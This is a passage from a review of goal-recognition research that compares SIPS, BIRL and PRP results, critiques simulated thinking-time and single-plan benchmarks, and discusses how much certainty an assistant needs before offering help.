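| Block-stacking (5 goals) | 0.78, 0.84, 0.91 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.56 | 0.73, 0.80, 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | 0.65, 0.87, 0.87 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.94, 1.00, 1.00 |

Ordinary BIRL did no better than chance on the gems and Intrusion Detection tasks because its calculation had not converged. These results are therefore weak evidence against assuming offline planning. Oracle BIRL was behind SIPS early in three tasks but ahead in all four by the last measurement.

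SIPS was much faster on the larger tasks. In the gem game, it averaged 0.86 seconds per observation, compared with 154 seconds for ordinary BIRL. The two methods ran in different programming languages on different computers, which may account for some of the difference, but SIPS also examined far fewer states, about 2,100 compared with 250,000. In Taxi, which has only 125 states, ordinary BIRL was faster, at 0.16 seconds compared with 2.55 for SIPS.

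#### A slower offline method did better

The researchers also ran their version of PRP, which computes an optimal plan from the actor's current position to each goal after each observation. The next table compares it with SIPS on the paths the online planner generated.

| Task | SIPS, true goal first | PRP, true goal first | SIPS, seconds per observation | PRP, seconds per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
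| Taxi | 0.46, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.33, 1.00, 1.00 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Gems | 0.75, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.83 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Block-stacking | 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 4.4 | 38.9 |
| Intrusion Detection | 0.58, 0.80, 0.80 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 26.6 | 330 |

PRP did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, even though it assumed the wrong kind of actor. Part of the reason is that SIPS only approximates the likelihood. On Intrusion Detection, SIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80 from the halfway point, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A spread that wide is possible only if nearly every probability was close to zero or one, so SIPS had practically eliminated the true goal on about a fifth of the paths. It used ten imaginary actors per goal and, in these tests, had no rejuvenation step to bring back a goal it had lost. More imaginary actors might have fixed this without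 changing the planning assumption.

In most of the tasks, actors can also undo their mistakes. PRP has trouble when they can't, as on the gem paths where the actor gets stuck, and these averages include few such cases.

A method can rank the true goal first and still give it a low probability. Halfway through the Taxi paths, PRP always ranked the true goal first, but gave it an average probability of 0.35, barely above the one third expected by chance. A program that acts on the leading goal would always choose correctly at that point, but one that waits until it is 80% sure would usually do nothing. Halfway through the gem game, the two methods ranked the true goal first about equally often, but SIPS gave it an average probability of 0.51 and PRP 0.38.

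### When the actor plans differently

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on actors that did not match its settings. When the actors were optimal, SIPS ranked the true goal first three quarters of the way through 80% of paths, in both the gem and block-stacking games. It could therefore usually recognise the goals of actors who made no planning mistakes, even though it assumed an online planner.

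SIPS was less accurate when gem-seekers searched much less than it assumed. When it assumed an average search budget of 38 states but the true average was eight, it ranked the right gem first on 53% of paths. Correcting the assumption raised this to 73%. The opposite error did not reduce accuracy. When the gem-seekers averaged 38 states and SIPS assumed eight, it ranked the right gem first on 77% of paths, compared with 73% under the correct setting. Simulated gem-seekers with short plans replan often, which may help them keep up with the observed path.

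A wrong heuristic estimate was more damaging in the block-stacking game. SIPS normally used an estimate that allows for the steps needed to reach each part of the goal. When it instead assumed that actors only count the unmet goal conditions, its score fell from about 0.8 to 0.33. When the actors did use this crude count, SIPS scored only 0.37 even with the right assumption, because their behaviour was close to random.

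The researchers then tested SIPS on five people, who each completed 15 assigned goals in each game. SIPS ranked the assigned goal first 79% of the time for gems and 73% for words. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not report results for PRP or BIRL on the same paths, so an offline method might have done equally well.

### Single steps, whole plans and thinking times

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used ten standard planning tasks to compare PRP with real-time PRP, which scores each move by estimated costs. The programs received only the first quarter of each path. For each task, the researchers divided the true goal's average rank by the rank expected from random guessing, then added up the ten results. Random guessing would score 10, and always ranking the true goal first would score about 2.1.

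| Evidence | Real-time PRP | PRP |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 6.06 | 6.22 |
| Actions and thinking times predicted by A-LH | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| Actions and thinking times predicted by a cruder formula | 7.48 | 7.10 |

With actions alone, the totals are nearly equal, but real-time PRP did better on seven tasks, PRP did better on two, and they tied on one. PRP's largest advantage was in Sokoban, where it gave the true goal an average rank of 2.02. Real-time PRP gave it 3.52, and random guessing would give 3.5. A complete Sokoban plan may require counter-intuitive pushes, which a program that relies on rough estimates can easily misread. Sokoban is also the puzzle in which an online model best predicted human judgements, although that model counted the moves of simulated actors instead of using real-time PRP's formula.

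#### Why the simulated times flatter the recogniser

The improvement from thinking times looks large, but the benchmark paths didn't include any times, so the researchers generated them. They ran A-LH 100 times from each state with the true goal and averaged the amount of search. The recogniser then used A-LH to predict the times for each candidate goal, so its predictions for the true goal were bound to be very close to the generated times.

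Suppose A-LH examines 10, 40 and 10 states before three successive moves towards the true goal, and 30, 20 and 10 before the same moves towards another goal. If A-LH also generates the observed times, they will match the predictions for the true goal exactly and differ from those for the other goal by 40 states in total. A real person might instead pause for the equivalent of 20 states before each move. These pauses differ from the predictions for the true goal by 40 states and from those for the other goal by only 20, so the same recogniser would count them as evidence for the wrong goal.

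The researchers also kept the moves from the original benchmark and discarded the ones A-LH chose, so the simulated actor paused like an online planner but followed a plan from a different program.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the recogniser's success with these times is unsurprising. Their cruder formula predicts pauses from how close the two best moves are in estimated cost, which is one part of A-LH's stopping rule. Both methods did worse with this formula than when they ignored time. Using its predictions only to break ties avoided this harm, with a score of 6.16.

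The researchers also tried real thinking times. Fifty people solved 24 Sokoban puzzles, made from six boards with four possible goals each. The first move was forced, so only the pause before it could reveal the goal. With these pauses, the recogniser gave the true goal an average rank of 1.75 out of four, against 2.5 by chance. This is much better evidence that timing helps. But an offline planner would do all her thinking in that pause, so the result doesn't favour online planning. The statistics also treat each puzzle as a single case, which suggests that the researchers combined the times of many people, and one person's pause would be a much noisier clue.

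Later pauses are harder to interpret because people remember what they have already worked out. Zhang suggests adding a share of each earlier pause to the current one. If the share shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each step back and the pauses last 100, 200 and 50 units, the estimated effort behind the third move is 50 + 0.8 × 200 + 0.64 × 100 = 274 units. On 30 simulated block-stacking paths, this correction raised the similarity between pauses and planning effort from 0.75 to 0.96. Again, versions of the same planner generated both sets of times, so the correction still needs to be tested on people.

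### Benchmarks with one path per goal

The paths in a benchmark can favour some recognisers even without simulated times. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the standard benchmarks all come from planners that search forward with a heuristic, and usually contain only one plan even though an actor could have followed several.

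Suppose an actor has to clear two piles of blocks, and either order takes the same number of moves. If the benchmark's planner always clears the left pile first, every test path will begin there. A recogniser built on a similar planner will easily find plans that begin on the left, but might find only a longer plan that begins on the right. It will then score well on the benchmark but badly on an actor who prefers to start on the right. PRP with a planner that guarantees optimal plans would avoid this problem, because it would find that both orders take the same number of moves. Zhang and colleagues used a faster planner without that guarantee.

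Abdelwahed and colleagues generated five plans for each goal and randomly removed actions from each plan. They tested a program that scores goals by *landmarks*, facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. In one block-stacking example, given half the actions, the program recognised the goal from only one of the five plans.

The researchers then repeated the scoring with increasingly strict requirements. The table shows the share of the program's chosen goals that were correct when it had to recognise a goal from at least one of the five plans and when it had to do so from all five.

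| Actions observed | At least one plan | All five plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

Planner bias explains at most part of the fall from 57% to 13%, because recognising the goal from all five plans is harder than recognising it from one. A program that recognised the goal from any single plan 80% of the time, with independent errors, would recognise it from all five only 33% of the time. To measure the bias directly, researchers could compare a program's success on the original planner's paths with its success on one alternative plan at a time.

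The new benchmark is also limited as a test of offline against online planning assumptions. All five plans are complete plans from one planner, so they add variety but don't include actors who replan partway through. A recogniser that assumes offline planning could do very well on the benchmark and still fail with people who replan. The same limit applies to the action-only comparison from 2023, whose paths came from one of these standard benchmarks.

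### Learning from limited or biased actors

Many recent recognisers still assume that agents act efficiently. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) treats optimal plans as the most rational, and *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* scores actions by the estimated cost of the best plan that follows them. Other researchers have tried to model human limits directly, but most of these limits are unrelated to replanning.

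#### Habits

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who always walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north, although a route that starts east is just as short. If she sets off east, she is probably going to work. A recogniser that considers only distance can't tell where she is going, because starting east suits both destinations. GRAIL instead learns from recorded journeys how she behaves when pursuing each goal.

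In simulations of such preferences on a small grid with two goals, GRAIL had a perfect F1 score, which accounts for both missed goals and false alarms, after seeing 20–40% of a path. A recogniser based on learned optimal behaviour scored between 0.3 and 0.5, roughly what guessing would achieve. When the paths included needless turns and there were six possible goals, GRAIL's simplest version scored 0.84 after 30% of the path, against 0.57 for the other recogniser. With two goals and an optimal actor, it scored lower than the other recogniser after 10% of the path, at 0.73 against 0.80.

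These tests concern habits and wasted movements. The person who likes the park could have planned her whole route at home. GRAIL might also learn to account for bad plans if the recorded journeys contained them, but it scores each action from the current state, without using the actor's earlier path. In the corridor, it would learn that someone without a badge sometimes walks east and sometimes west through the same squares, but not that the walk west usually follows a visit to the locked door. It also needs recordings labelled with the true goal, which a machine in a new building wouldn't have.

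#### Attention

Banerjee and colleagues simulated drivers who overlook some of the objects on the road. They tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a driver sees everything, could explain 100 journeys by a driver who tends to ignore ice. The method could adjust the amount of noise, the value of future rewards, and a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones.

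Even with all of these, it fitted the journeys poorly. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed one of them, moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination. When the researchers modelled attention instead, they could recover the biases of 215 simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. But they assumed they already knew what the drivers wanted, and inferring both the goal and the bias is harder. They have not yet tried the method on human drivers.

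#### Foresight

The work of Kim and colleagues is closest to online planning because their model varies how far ahead a person looks. Some of its advantage over the standard model came simply from combining several planning depths. A version that kept the mixture of depths fixed within each journey still beat the standard model. It correctly predicted 62% of actions for the 52 pedestrians and 68% for the 47 drivers, compared with 65% and 72% when the mixture could change with the situation.

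The new model predicted people's actions better than the standard model, but the two inferred fairly similar rewards. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same model. A program that imitated people's actions without inferring any reward predicted them better than either model, getting 69% right for pedestrians and 79% for drivers. Predicting the next action well is therefore a poor test of whether a machine has found the true goal. To test that, researchers would have to assign people different goals, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did.

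### Mistakes, preferences and offers of help

A machine that assumes full planning may mistake an error for a preference. If a driver crosses ice because she hasn't noticed it, a program that assumes she planned with full knowledge may infer that she likes driving on ice. A car that learned from her this way might then choose icy roads for her.

A machine that assumes shallow planning may do the reverse and treat a deliberate detour as a mistake to correct. Suppose someone in the corridor walks to the locked meeting room to read a notice on the door, then turns back towards the kitchen. The machine infers that she forgot her badge and brings it to her.

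How much certainty a machine needs depends on the help it offers. Suppose it can tell the actor at the junction that the right road is shorter if she wants A. This saves her four steps if she does, but if she wants B, the distraction is as bad for her as one extra step. Telling her is therefore worthwhile if the probability of A is above 0.2. With the earlier numbers, the probability of A after a left turn is above 0.2 unless the machine estimates at least an 88% chance that she noticed the detour. So it should usually tell her, even if it estimates that she probably planned well.

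Now suppose the machine can instead steer her onto the right road, which adds ten steps if she wants B. It should do so only if the probability that she wants A is above 0.71. A left turn never raises that probability above 0.64, even if the machine is certain that she looked only one step ahead, so it should never take over on this evidence.

Zhang's smart home example involves a similar choice. If someone stands at the fridge for over a minute, the system infers that she is planning a meal and might turn on the kitchen lights, suggest recipes or preheat the oven. If she is only reading a message on her phone, turning on the lights does no harm, but preheating the oven wastes energy and could be dangerous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that assistants should respect people's autonomy and get their consent, and warn that governments and others could use the same inferences for surveillance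 or manipulation.

Watching someone for longer doesn't always correct a wrong assumption. Suppose a person wants to visit A but turns left by mistake on three mornings. An observer who assumes offline planning multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 28 each time, and ends up favouring B by more than 20,000 to one. If the person instead wants B and prefers the left road, an observer who assumes a one-step search will favour A by more than five to one after three mornings.

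Recording where she ends up would correct the second error, because she reaches B every time, but it might not correct the first. If she gives up at the detour each morning, the record will contain no completed journeys to A, and a machine that learns from it will infer that she doesn't want to go there.
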